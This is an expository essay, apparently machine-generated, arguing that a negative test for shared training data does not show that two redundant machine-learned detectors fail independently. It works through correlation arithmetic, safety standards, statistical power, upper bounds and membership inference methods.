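# Why failing to detect shared training data does not show that learned channels are independent

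## Redundant channels, shared data and the inference at issue

Redundancy is a standard way to make a system safer than its parts. Engineers install two or more components, called channels, that perform the same function in parallel, so that one can cover for another's failure. Aircraft and nuclear plants have used this design for decades, and it now also appears in systems built with machine learning, where each channel is a model that has learned its task from examples. A redundancy argument claims that the system is safer than any one of its channels because the channels seldom fail on the same input.

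Two models that learned from the same examples may have learned the same mistakes, so a claim that learned channels are independent depends partly on their training data. If the developers kept full training records, an assessor can look up what data the models share. Otherwise, the assessor may fall back on post hoc tests, which examine the finished models or whatever datasets survive. Finding no shared data with such a test does not show that the channels are independent, because the tests miss a good deal of sharing and because models can fail together even without shared data.

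Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors from different suppliers. Each detector processes camera images frame by frame, and the car brakes if either one reports a pedestrian, so the pair fails only when both miss a pedestrian. This rule also causes more false alarms, since either detector can trigger the brakes alone. Each detector misses the pedestrian in 1 of every 10,000 frames that contain one. Supplier A has kept most of the images from its last round of training but has no record of the data used earlier. Supplier B can provide the finished model and a partial list of datasets. The suppliers and figures are invented, and the figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

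### The product rule and the correlation term

If the two detectors fail independently, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is the product of their failure probabilities, 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 1e-8, or one frame in 100 million. At 20 frames per second with a pedestrian always in view, a single detector would miss the pedestrian in one frame about every eight minutes, and both would miss in the same frame about every 1,400 hours.

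This rule is appealing largely because it reduces the amount of testing needed. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) shows that even in the ideal case, where testers observe no failures, they need about 3/p test frames to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. Demonstrating 1e-8 for the pair directly would take some 300 million labelled frames. Demonstrating 1e-4 for each detector takes about 37,000 frames apiece, including a small correction for making two claims at once, and the product rule then gives 1e-8 for the pair without further testing. The saving is even larger at the scale of real driving. In the paper's most favourable scenario for showing that a car's perception is safe enough, the estimate is 1.5 trillion frames for a direct test and 52.2 million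 for two independent subsystems.

The product rule holds only if the channels fail independently, and common-cause failures violate that condition. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements that results directly from a single event or root cause. If the elements also fail in the same manner, it is a common-mode failure, which a monitor that compares them can miss. ISO's example is a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a gap of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors err together, the gap stays small and the system detects no fault. Similarly, if two detectors both miss a pedestrian, their outputs agree, so comparing them does not reveal the failure.

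Software is especially prone to this. Two identical mechanical parts may wear out at different times, but two copies of a program given the same input will do the same thing. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) gives examples. The Ariane 5 launcher carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. A numeric overflow shut down the backup, then the active unit shut down for the same reason, and the launcher was lost. In June 2020 an Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost simultaneously at touchdown in Taipei, and the crew stopped it about 30 feet short of the end of the runway. The software's service history had given no warning, with more than 8.7 million flight cycles and no other observed fault of that kind.

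Engineers respond by making the channels different. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the failures of the diverse components, according to Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov's guidance for the automotive industry in *Mitigating potential deviations*.

Let F1 equal 1 on a frame where the first detector fails and 0 elsewhere, and let F2 do the same for the second. The probability of joint failure is the average of F1 × F2 over all frames. By the definition of covariance, that average equals the product of the two separate averages plus the covariance of F1 and F2. The covariance in turn equals the correlation coefficient, ρ (rho), times the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so for two channels with the same failure probability p:

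p_system = ρp(1 − p) + p²

With ρ = 0, the first term vanishes and the product rule returns. With ρ = 1, the expression reduces to p, and the second detector adds nothing. Between these values, the first term dominates even when ρ is small. For example, a correlation of 0.01, which a statistician in most other fields would treat as no correlation, gives a joint miss probability of 9.999e-7 + 1e-8, or about 1.01e-6, when p = 0.0001. That is roughly 100 times the figure from the product rule, and it means one joint miss in 14 hours of footage instead of one in 1,400.

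Under independence, the second detector misses 1 in 10,000 of the frames that the first has missed, the same rate as on any other frame. At ρ = 0.01 it misses about 1 in 100 of them. The second detector still catches most of the frames that the first misses, so the pair may look diverse in a test, but its miss rate on those frames is about 100 times the rate assumed under independence. To keep the joint failure probability within a factor of two of the product of the individual probabilities, ρ must be no larger than about 0.0001. Because this limit is about equal to p, it becomes stricter as the individual channels become safer.

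Redundancy reduces the amount of test data needed by less when the channels are correlated. In Gottschalk and colleagues' driving scenario, a correlation of 0.01 raises the requirement from 52.2 million frames to 36.9 billion.

Gottschalk and colleagues showed that proving ρ is low enough to justify the product rule takes about as many frames as testing the whole system directly. In the running example, testers need some 30,000 of the first detector's misses to show that the second detector fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 of them. Each miss takes about 10,000 frames to find, so the test needs about 300 million frames, the same as the direct test. A developer who cannot collect enough frames for the direct test therefore cannot establish independence by testing either, and has to argue for it from something else, such as the way the channels were built.

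### What the standards ask of an independence claim

Under functional safety standards, engineers may not assume independence. ISO 26262 grades requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least stringent) to D. In ASIL decomposition, an engineer may assign redundant safety requirements to separate elements and develop each to a lower level, but only if the elements have "sufficient independence". The standard's notion of dependence is close to the formula above. In the definition reproduced on Ansys' software documentation page *ISO 26262 Definitions*, failures are dependent if their joint probability is not the simple product of their separate probabilities.

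Part 9 of the ISO standard has a full clause on the analysis of dependent failures and an annex with a framework for identifying them. The analyst looks for any single event or cause that could defeat supposedly independent elements together and so violate a safety goal. The standard lists seven groups of causes to consider. It is much less definite about how much residual dependence is acceptable, and the analysis does not normally produce a value of ρ.

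IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO adapted ISO 26262, does offer a number, the beta factor, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that engineers expect to affect the other channels as well. They derive beta from a score based on a series of questions about the design. In the two-channel formula beta plays nearly the same role as ρ, and a beta of 1% in the running example puts joint failure at about 1e-6. But the scoring method is for hardware and supplies no beta for a pair of neural networks. For software, Ashmore and colleagues cite a requirement in Part 3 of IEC 61508 to carry out "a suitable common cause failure analysis" and to defend against any credible mechanism it identifies. They also cite a caution in DO-178C, the main assurance standard for airborne software, that the degree of dissimilarity between two versions of a program is not usually measurable. Developers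 of airborne software therefore usually count dissimilarity as protection in addition to their other assurance work.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the automotive standards to artificial intelligence. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes it as covering unsafe vehicle behaviour that arises from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements, and describes its guidance on system architecture as generic. The paper itself lists parallel, dissimilar machine-learned components, with voting or merging of their results, among the measures that can compensate for the limited integrity of a single component. Developers who use this measure must still show that the components in their own system are dissimilar in a way that matters.

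This analysis assumes that someone can find out how the channels were developed. For the two detectors, an analyst would want the training records, which are missing.

### Forms that sharing can take

DO-178C also warns, in Ashmore and colleagues' summary, that whatever developers complete before the versions diverge remains a possible source of common errors, most obviously a shared set of requirements. A wrong requirement produces wrong behaviour in every version, however separately the teams work. The warning carries over to learned channels, where training examples take the place of requirements. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training examples as a learned component's specification, one that is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Two detectors with the same training data therefore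 have the same specification, including its gaps.

Channels can share data in much less direct ways than by using two copies of one file. The table applies six forms of sharing to the running example. Its last column covers the images that each supplier used to train its own detector.

| Form of sharing | How it could arise in the two detectors | Would the suppliers' own training sets have a record in common? |
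|---|---|---|
| Identical records | Both suppliers used the same public driving dataset | Yes |
| Near-duplicates | Supplier B holds cropped or recompressed copies of Supplier A's frames, or neighbouring frames from the same clips | Only in altered form |
| Common source | Both bought footage from one fleet operator, recorded on different days | Not necessarily |
| Common labels | One annotation firm marked the pedestrians for both, under one rulebook | Not necessarily |
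| Common pretrained model | Both started from the same published image network and adapted it | Not necessarily |
| Data generated by the same model | Both filled in rare scenes with output from the same image generator | Not necessarily |

Only the first form guarantees an exact match, but the others can do as much damage. A person usually labels a training image by drawing a box around each object and naming what is inside. The National Academies list missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong names among the causes of poor performance. Suppose both suppliers use the same annotation firm, whose rules require staff to skip anyone more than half hidden behind a parked car. Both detectors will learn not to count such people as pedestrians, even if the suppliers share no images.

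Accidental patterns in footage from a common source can have a similar effect. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. If one operator's cars recorded nearly all their pedestrians at marked crossings, two detectors trained on that operator's footage could each come to depend on the crossing, even if the footage came from different days and contained no duplicate frames.

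If both detectors were built from the same pretrained model, the shared data was used in an earlier stage of training. Many developers start with a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images, then adjust it with their own. The two suppliers' own datasets could have no images in common, and both detectors could still carry over whatever the original network learned, or failed to learn, from images that neither supplier has held. Supplier A's records would not show this, because they cover only the last round of training.

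### From a negative test to a claim of independence

Three kinds of post hoc test are in common use, and each requires different inputs. Membership inference uses a finished model's behaviour to estimate whether a single record was in its training data. A contamination test checks whether a finished model was trained on a particular evaluation set. Duplicate search compares two datasets for identical or similar records and needs no model.

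None of these methods can determine from two models alone whether their training data overlapped. To look for sharing between the detectors, an assessor needs candidate data, and the obvious source here is the images that Supplier A kept. The assessor could use those images to run membership inference on Supplier B's model, or search for duplicates between them and whichever of Supplier B's listed datasets are still available. Both checks would miss Supplier A's earlier training data. They would also miss any data absent from Supplier B's list, unless it matched an image that Supplier A kept.

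Suppose the assessor does all this and finds no shared data. Concluding that the channels fail independently would still take two largely unrelated inferences. The first is that the channels share no data because the test was negative, and the second is that their failures are independent because they share no data.

The absence step infers that nothing is shared because nothing was found. Whether this inference holds depends on the test's statistical power, meaning how often it would detect sharing that exists, and on whether it was designed to detect the relevant form of sharing. For example, a duplicate search that would find every copied image still cannot detect a shared set of labeling rules.

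Even a perfect test showing that two detectors share no training data would not establish that their failures are independent. Shared training data is only one possible common cause of failure. Detectors with no data in common still encounter the same fog and the same half-hidden pedestrians, and Gottschalk and colleagues measured error correlations above 0.5 between small image classifiers trained on separate data. The redundancy calculation for the two detectors requires an error correlation, ρ, of around 0.0001, and a search for shared records does not measure ρ.

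## What a negative test result says, in numbers

Most tests for shared training data are statistical hypothesis tests. The assessor starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data contradict it. For the two pedestrian detectors, the null hypothesis is that Supplier B's model learned from none of the images that Supplier A kept. The assessor computes a score from the model's behaviour on those images, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a score at least that high if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05, the assessor rejects the null hypothesis and reports sharing. Otherwise the test is negative.

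The threshold sets the false-positive rate, which is the probability that the test is positive when no images are shared, so a threshold of 0.05 gives a rate of 5%. The test's power to detect sharing that exists is not set by the threshold alone. It also depends on how strong a trace the shared images leave in the model, which the assessor does not control and often does not know.

A test can therefore have an acceptable false-positive rate and still be useless. Suppose an assessor ignores the detectors and reports shared training data at random, 5% of the time. The false-positive rate and the power are then both 5%. The result is negative 95% of the time, whether the two detectors were trained on separate data or are copies of each other.

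In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments, because the word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

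Even a long run of negative results can mislead if each study is weak. Altman and Bland describe a combined analysis of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. It found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but only five of the trials were statistically significant on their own. The other 19 were "negative" trials of a treatment that worked, and they helped delay its acceptance.

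Tests for training data can miss data that a model was trained on. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, trained a small language model further on known collections of text and then ran an existing dataset-level test on five of them. At the 0.05 threshold, the test missed three of the five. For a collection of biomedical texts, the p-value was 0.78, higher than the 0.60 that the same test gave for the original model, which had never seen those texts. So even a p-value far above the threshold is not a sign that the data are absent. When the null hypothesis is true, all p-values between 0 and 1 are about equally likely, and a test with low power produces nearly the same distribution when the null hypothesis is false.

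### How much a negative result should change a belief

Taken literally, though, the title of Altman and Bland's note is too strong. If a test comes back positive more often with sharing than without it, it must come back negative less often with sharing. A negative result therefore makes sharing less probable, even if the test's power only slightly exceeds its false-positive rate. How much less probable depends on how likely the test was to catch sharing. An essay on the website Read the Sequences uses gaps in the fossil record as an example. Few animals leave fossils, so failing to find an intermediate species is evidence, though very weak, that it never existed.

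The negative likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of a negative result if there is sharing, divided by the probability of a negative result if there is none:

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

To update a belief, the assessor converts the probability of sharing into odds (the probability of sharing divided by the probability of no sharing), multiplies the odds by this ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, while a ratio near 0 nearly rules out sharing.

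Suppose the assessor starts with a 50% probability that the channels share training data, which is odds of 1. If the test has 5% power and a 1% false-positive rate, a negative result multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The probability of sharing falls only to 49%, so the assessor has learned almost nothing despite the test's low false-positive rate.

A stronger test, with 40% power and a 5% false-positive rate, has a ratio of 0.60/0.95, or 0.63. A negative result from it lowers the probability of sharing from 50% to 39%. Lowering that probability from 50% to 5% would require 95% power at the same false-positive rate.

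Positive results from the same tests are much stronger evidence. The corresponding ratio is power divided by the false-positive rate, which is 5 for the weaker test and 8 for the stronger one, so a positive result would raise the probability of sharing from 50% to 83% or 89%. This suits a copyright holder who wants to show that a developer used some text, since a holder who misses a case loses an opportunity but does not make a false accusation. Missed cases are the dangerous errors in a redundancy argument, because channels that share training data may then be treated as independent.

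The probability of sharing after a negative result also depends on the assessor's initial estimate. If both suppliers work in an industry where nearly everyone uses the same few public driving datasets, the assessor may reasonably start at 90%. A negative result from the stronger test then lowers the estimate to 85%.

Repeating tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Five negative results, from tests that each have 40% power and a 5% false-positive rate, would reduce a 50% probability of shared training data to about 9% if the tests' errors were independent. But five scores computed from the same model's outputs on the same images will often miss the same records, so the later negatives add little to the first. An assessor who cites the 9% figure as evidence that the detectors are independent is assuming that the tests are independent too.

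These updates also treat sharing as yes or no, but a test's power depends on how much is shared. A test that usually catches Supplier B using all of Supplier A's images may almost never catch it using 1% of them. In *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the fraction of a dataset used to train a model. Two yes-or-no methods, both perfect when a model had used either all of the dataset or none of it, missed small fractions and gave inconsistent results for intermediate ones. Such a method could report that a developer had used the dataset when the true share was 50%, and that the developer had not when it was 60%. It is usually more informative to ask how large the shared fraction could be, given the test result.

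### An upper bound when every record tests negative

Suppose Supplier A kept 200,000 images. The assessor draws m of them at random and tests each one separately to see whether Supplier B's model learned from it. Let s be the fraction of the 200,000 images that Supplier B used, and let t be the power of the test on a single image. Assume for now that false positives are rare enough to ignore.

A randomly drawn image tests positive only if Supplier B used it, which has probability s, and the test then detects this, which has probability t. Each draw therefore has probability st of testing positive and 1 − st of testing negative. If the draws are independent, the probability that all m test negative is

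(1 − st)^m ≈ e^(−mst)

The approximation is good when st is small. The assessor wants the largest s that is still reasonably compatible with the result, so the next step is to set this probability to 5% and solve for s. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives mst ≈ 3 and

s ≈ 3 / (m × t)

If the true shared fraction were larger than this bound, every test would come back negative less than 5% of the time. In that sense, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the fraction is no larger than the bound.

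With t = 1 the formula is the rule of three, which also gives the 3/p failure-free test frames needed to show a failure rate below p. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to the question of when absence of evidence can count as evidence of absence. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but the same answer from only 10% of them is much weaker evidence. The example assumes that people answer truthfully. The equivalent assumption for a test of training data is perfect power, and dividing by t removes that assumption.

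For 1,000 images and perfect power, the bound is 0.3%, or 600 of Supplier A's 200,000 images. At 5% power, it is 6%, or 12,000 images, which is the same bound that 50 images would give at perfect power. The test result is 1,000 negatives out of 1,000 at either power, and the assessor's report might well look the same too.

Testing more images lowers the bound until the assessor has tested all 200,000. Sampling then no longer matters, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether the test missed images that Supplier B used. If Supplier B used k of them, the test misses all k with probability (1 − t)^k. At 5% power, this probability stays above 5% for k up to 58, so a completely clean result is compatible with up to 58 shared images at 95% confidence. Limiting the overlap to about 0.03% of Supplier A's kept images would be a strong finding, but no number of clean results from an imperfect test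 would show that the two suppliers share nothing.

### Correcting for false positives

Real tests do produce false positives, so a completely clean result is rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the assessor should expect about 10 positives among 1,000 images even if Supplier B used none of them. The chance of seeing no positives is about 1 in 23,000. The assessor will instead see a modest number of positives and have to judge whether there are more than false positives alone would produce.

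Epidemiologists have a standard method for this, because they often need to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes in both directions. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let q be the fraction of records that test positive and f the false-positive rate. Positives come from shared records, which make up a fraction s and test positive at rate t, and from unshared records, which make up the rest and test positive at rate f:

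q = st + (1 − s)f

Solving for s gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

s = (q − f) / (t − f)

The numerator is how far the number of positives exceeds the number expected from false positives alone. Dividing by the denominator scales this excess up to account for the shared records that the test misses. If t equals f, the denominator is zero and the formula fails. As Edwards and colleagues explain, a test that is equally likely to be positive for healthy and sick people gives the same fraction of positives whatever the true prevalence.

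Tong and colleagues apply the same correction to training data. They run a membership test on every record in a dataset, subtract the false-positive rate from each guess, divide by the difference between power and false-positive rate, and average the results. To measure the two rates, they train at least one reference model on a known random half of the dataset. On small image classifiers, they varied the fraction of the dataset used in training from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and the average error stayed below 0.1 at every fraction. Counting positive guesses without the correction did worse because the count includes false positives.

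Suppose the assessor tests 10,000 of Supplier A's images, using a test with 5% power and a 1% false-positive rate, and 100 come back positive. Then q is 1%, the rate expected from false positives alone, so the estimated shared fraction is zero.

The upper bound is another matter. When the two error rates are certain, the standard error of the estimate, in the formula that Edwards and colleagues give, is

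√(q(1 − q)/m) / (t − f)

The square root is about 0.1 percentage points. Dividing it by t − f, which is 0.04, gives a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. A one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, at about 4.1%.

Counting images shows why the bound is so high. If Supplier B had used 4.1% of the sample, or 410 images, the test would catch about 20 of them. The remaining 9,590 would produce about 96 false positives, for a total of about 116. But the number of positives varies by about 10 from one sample to another by chance, so 100 positives would not be very surprising. The test could therefore fail to reveal the sharing even if 410 of the images were shared.

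The table gives upper bounds for several tests. In the rows with false positives, the number of positives is set to exactly what false positives alone would produce, so the estimate is zero.

| Power | False-positive rate | 95% upper bound, 10,000 records | 95% upper bound, 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | negligible | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 40% | negligible | 0.075% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | negligible | 0.6% | 0.06% |
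| 40% | 5% | 1.0% | 0.32% |
| 5% | 1% | 4.1% | 1.3% |

Testing ten times as many records makes the bound ten times smaller if the test has no false positives, but only about three times smaller if it does, because the bound then shrinks with the square root of the number of records. To reduce the 4.1% bound by a factor of ten, the assessor would have to test a million images, five times as many as Supplier A kept.

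Even these bounds are somewhat optimistic. The formula assumes that the number of positives follows a bell curve, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that intervals calculated this way perform poorly. An exact binomial calculation gives 4.5% instead of 4.1%. With only 1,000 images and 10 positives, it gives 17% instead of 13%.

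The correction can also give a negative shared fraction, which is impossible. If only 80 of the 10,000 images test positive, it gives −5%, and even the upper bound is below zero. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, list frequent negative estimates as one of the method's two main problems. Some analysts, as in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, replace a negative estimate with zero. That is sensible for an estimate but would be a mistake for an upper bound, because having too few positives does not prove that nothing is shared. Chance may have produced unusually few false positives, or the assumed false-positive rate may be too high. Particle physicists have the same problem when they record fewer events than background noise should produce, and one of their usual methods adjusts the calculation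 so that the upper limit cannot fall below zero.

The other problem that Izbicki and colleagues list is that the basic formula treats estimated error rates as certain. In Edwards and colleagues' own example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African survey tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had found that the test detects 94.1% of infections and gives a false positive for 3.1% of uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, which the separate study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

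The detector example is sensitive in the same way. If the assessor had measured the 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 images that Supplier B's model certainly never saw, the upper bound would rise from 4.1% to about 14%. Such images are hard to find. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) points out that nobody can determine the true false-positive rate of such a test directly, and an assessor who estimates it from unsuitable images can be wrong by far more than sampling error.

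Some newer methods try to avoid the need for such images. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) make artificial non-members by having an image generator repaint each image under test. They then compare a model's behaviour on the original and repainted images to estimate what fraction of the originals were used to train it. Across five large image generators, with 1,000 images under test, the average error ranged from about 0.06 to 0.28, depending on the generator and the estimation method. They left out the case of zero use, on the grounds that existing yes-or-no tests already handle it. An assessor who hopes to show absence needs that case, and even an average error of 0.06 is too large to distinguish no sharing from several percent.

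### Making overlap the null hypothesis

In an ordinary test, "no sharing" is the default conclusion. The assessor can reach it by running a good test on detectors with separate data or a bad test on any detectors. Equivalence testing reverses the default, so a bad test no longer favors "no sharing". The assessor chooses a margin, δ (delta), and the null hypothesis is that the shared fraction is at least δ. The assessor can reject this hypothesis and claim that the shared fraction is smaller than δ only if the data would be improbable under that much sharing.

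In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) recommends that biologists use equivalence tests and confidence intervals to show that an effect is too small to matter. He notes that conventional p-values can count against a null hypothesis but never in its favour. For shared data, equivalence tests and upper bounds lead to the same conclusion. An assessor using a 5% threshold can reject the hypothesis that the overlap is at least δ exactly when the 95% upper bound is below δ.

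Suppose the margin is 1%, false positives are negligible, and 1,000 images all test negative. With perfect power, the upper bound on the overlap is 0.3%, so an assessor can claim that the overlap is below 1%. With 5% power, the ordinary test is still negative, but the bound is 6%, which is too high to support that claim. The assessor would then need 6,000 images, all negative.

A 1% false-positive rate raises the requirement to about 167,000 images, most of what Supplier A kept. Even with that many, the assessor would succeed only about half the time if nothing were shared. In the other half, chance would produce slightly more positives than expected and push the bound above 1%. A weak test therefore tends, rightly, to support no claim.

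The margin has to be greater than zero. No imperfect test can distinguish an overlap of zero from an overlap of one image, so an assessor who sets δ = 0 can never reject the null hypothesis. The assessor should also choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that lies above the bound. Altman and Bland's criticism of the vein trial applies here too. The trial's investigators had stated in advance what difference would matter, then claimed equivalence although their data did not exclude that difference.

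For clinical trials, doctors can say how large a difference would change their treatment. Nobody has an equivalent figure for training data, because the harm depends on what the detectors learned from the shared images as well as how many there were. Even a 1% margin would allow 2,000 shared images in a set of 200,000, and those could include every picture of a pedestrian in a wheelchair.

Shetty and colleagues reverse the null hypothesis in their test for language models, so rejecting it counts as evidence that a model never saw a given collection of text. But they assume that the developer used either the whole collection or none of it, and they say the test cannot handle partial use. Rejection therefore does not bound the shared fraction.

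### What the bounds take for granted

All of these bounds assume that the assessor drew the records at random from the data in question. For the detectors, a random sample of the images Supplier A kept supports a bound on the fraction of those images that Supplier B used, but not on data that Supplier A used earlier and did not keep.

The draws also need to be independent, and frames from the same video clip are not. Suppose the assessor's 1,000 images are 20 frames from each of 50 clips, and Supplier B acquired footage in whole clips. Either all 20 frames from a clip are shared or none are, so the sample amounts to 50 draws. Even with perfect power, the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

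The assessor has to know the power, at least to within a factor they can defend. When false positives are negligible, the bound is inversely proportional to the power. An assessor who assumes 40% and tests 1,000 images will report a bound of 0.75%, but if the true power is 5%, the correct bound is 6%. Assessors usually measure the power by running the test on models whose training data they know, and researchers who have done this for single records in large language models have often found low values. The measured power also has to apply to the model being assessed. Edwards and colleagues set the same condition for the Rogan-Gladen correction, which requires error rates that apply to the people in the main study. A power measured on a small model trained on each image a hundred times may be much too high for a large model trained on each image once.

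An average power can mislead even when it is correct. Suppose a test always detects the 5% of images that are strange and memorable, and never detects the rest. Its average power is 5%, and the bounds hold if Supplier B used a random selection of the images. But if Supplier B filtered out the strange ones before training, the power on the remaining images is zero. Similarly, when Tong and colleagues use one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, their estimate is biased if the records a developer chose are easier or harder to detect than the others. They correct for this by estimating the rates separately for each group of records, which requires knowing what the groups are.

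Most importantly, the power must be measured on the kind of sharing that the claim is about. Measuring it on exact copies does not show how well the test detects cropped or recompressed versions. A search for images cannot detect some kinds of sharing at all, such as the use of a common annotation firm. For these, the power equals the false-positive rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a negative result leaves the assessor's belief unchanged, however many images the search covered.

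## Membership inference on single records and how often it misses

Most measurements of a test's power on single records come from privacy research. If an outsider can tell that a hospital's model was trained on a particular patient's file, the model has leaked information about that patient, so researchers call membership inference an attack and try to make it as strong as they can. In the running example, the assessor is the attacker.

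### How the attacks work

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, a number that is high when the model's output fits a record badly. Training lowers a model's loss on the training records, so members tend to have lower loss than non-members. The assessor computes the loss on a record and reports a member if the loss is below a threshold. For an image classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For a language model, which predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to the record's tokens. The assessor needs these probabilities but does not need to know how the developer trained the model.

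A loss threshold does not reliably distinguish records a model trained on from records that are merely easy. Any competent detector has a low loss on a clear daylight photograph of a pedestrian, whether or not it trained on that photograph. Several attacks try to correct for this. One subtracts the loss of a second model, another divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, and a third compares the record with slightly altered copies of itself.

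Min-K% Prob, an attack on language models, uses only the least probable tokens in a text. An unseen text will usually contain a few unlikely words, such as a name or a date, and training on the text makes even those words more probable. If L is the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, then

Min-K% score = −(1/|L|) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens), summed over the tokens in L

and a low score points to membership. The attack needs the probability of every token, which some commercial services do not provide. It has no direct counterpart for an image classifier, which outputs one set of probabilities for the whole image.

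The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for difficulty record by record. The assessor trains many reference models with the same architecture and training method as the model under test, the target. Each reference model learns from a random half of a pool that contains the record, so about half of the models train on the record and half do not. The assessor computes every reference model's loss on the record and fits two bell curves, one to the losses of the models that trained on it and one to the losses of the rest. The score is the height of the first curve at the target's own loss, divided by the height of the second:

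LiRA score = p_in(loss) / p_out(loss)

Suppose Supplier B's detector has a loss of 0.25 on each of two images, so a single loss threshold would classify them the same way. The first image shows a man carrying a mattress. Reference models trained on it have an average loss of 0.2 and those not trained on it average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups, so the score is about 20. The second image shows a woman on an ordinary pavement. Its averages are 0.28 and 0.30, with the same standard deviation, so the score is about 1.08, which is almost no evidence either way.

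LiRA needs many reference models as well as the target's outputs. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used 128 after finding that 256 did almost no better. According to the survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), success depends on how closely the reference models and their data resemble the target and its data. An assessor with only Supplier B's finished model and a partial list of datasets would have to guess at much of what is needed to achieve that resemblance.

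A version of LiRA that needs less compute trains only models that have not seen the record, then checks whether the target model's loss on the record is unusually low compared with theirs. The assessor can reuse those models for new records, but has no estimate of the losses to expect if the target had trained on the record.

### Why AUC is a poor guide to power

Many papers summarise an attack by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots power against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC averages the power over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and most of those rates would produce too many false alarms to be useful to an assessor.

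Two attacks with the same AUC can have very different power at a low false-positive rate. An attack that identifies 10% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of 0.55, and its power is at least 10% however low the false-positive rate. Another attack might produce scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, with the members' curve shifted slightly. If its AUC is also 0.55, its power at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is only about 0.2%. Even if its AUC were 0.7, its power at that rate would be about 0.9%. The useful figure is therefore the power at a stated, low false-positive rate.

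### Language models that see each text once

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested the loss attack, Min-K% and the three corrected-loss attacks on Pythia, a family of open language models. Their main targets had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public text collection with separate training and test sets. Duan and colleagues took members from the training set and non-members from the test set, and removed duplicates between the two, so the groups differed in little besides membership.

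The attacks barely beat guessing. For the 12-billion-parameter model and a sample from the whole Pile, the AUC was 0.513 for the loss attack, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the best of the five attacks, which subtracted a second model's loss. No attack reached 0.6 on any individual source except GitHub code, where the highest AUC was about 0.72. True-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate showed similar trends.

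Duan and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that a model retains little trace of any one text when it sees an enormous collection about once. To support this, they ran membership inference attacks on another family of models, whose developers had varied the number of passes over the data. The AUC rose with each extra pass.

The second explanation is that members and non-members are often too similar to tell apart. In the average Wikipedia non-member, 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training set, and for biomedical papers the figure was 41.0%. Non-members with less overlap were easier to distinguish from members. But GitHub had the highest AUC despite an overlap of 76.9%, so other factors must matter too. Driving footage is likely to have the same problem, because many frames of city streets look alike.

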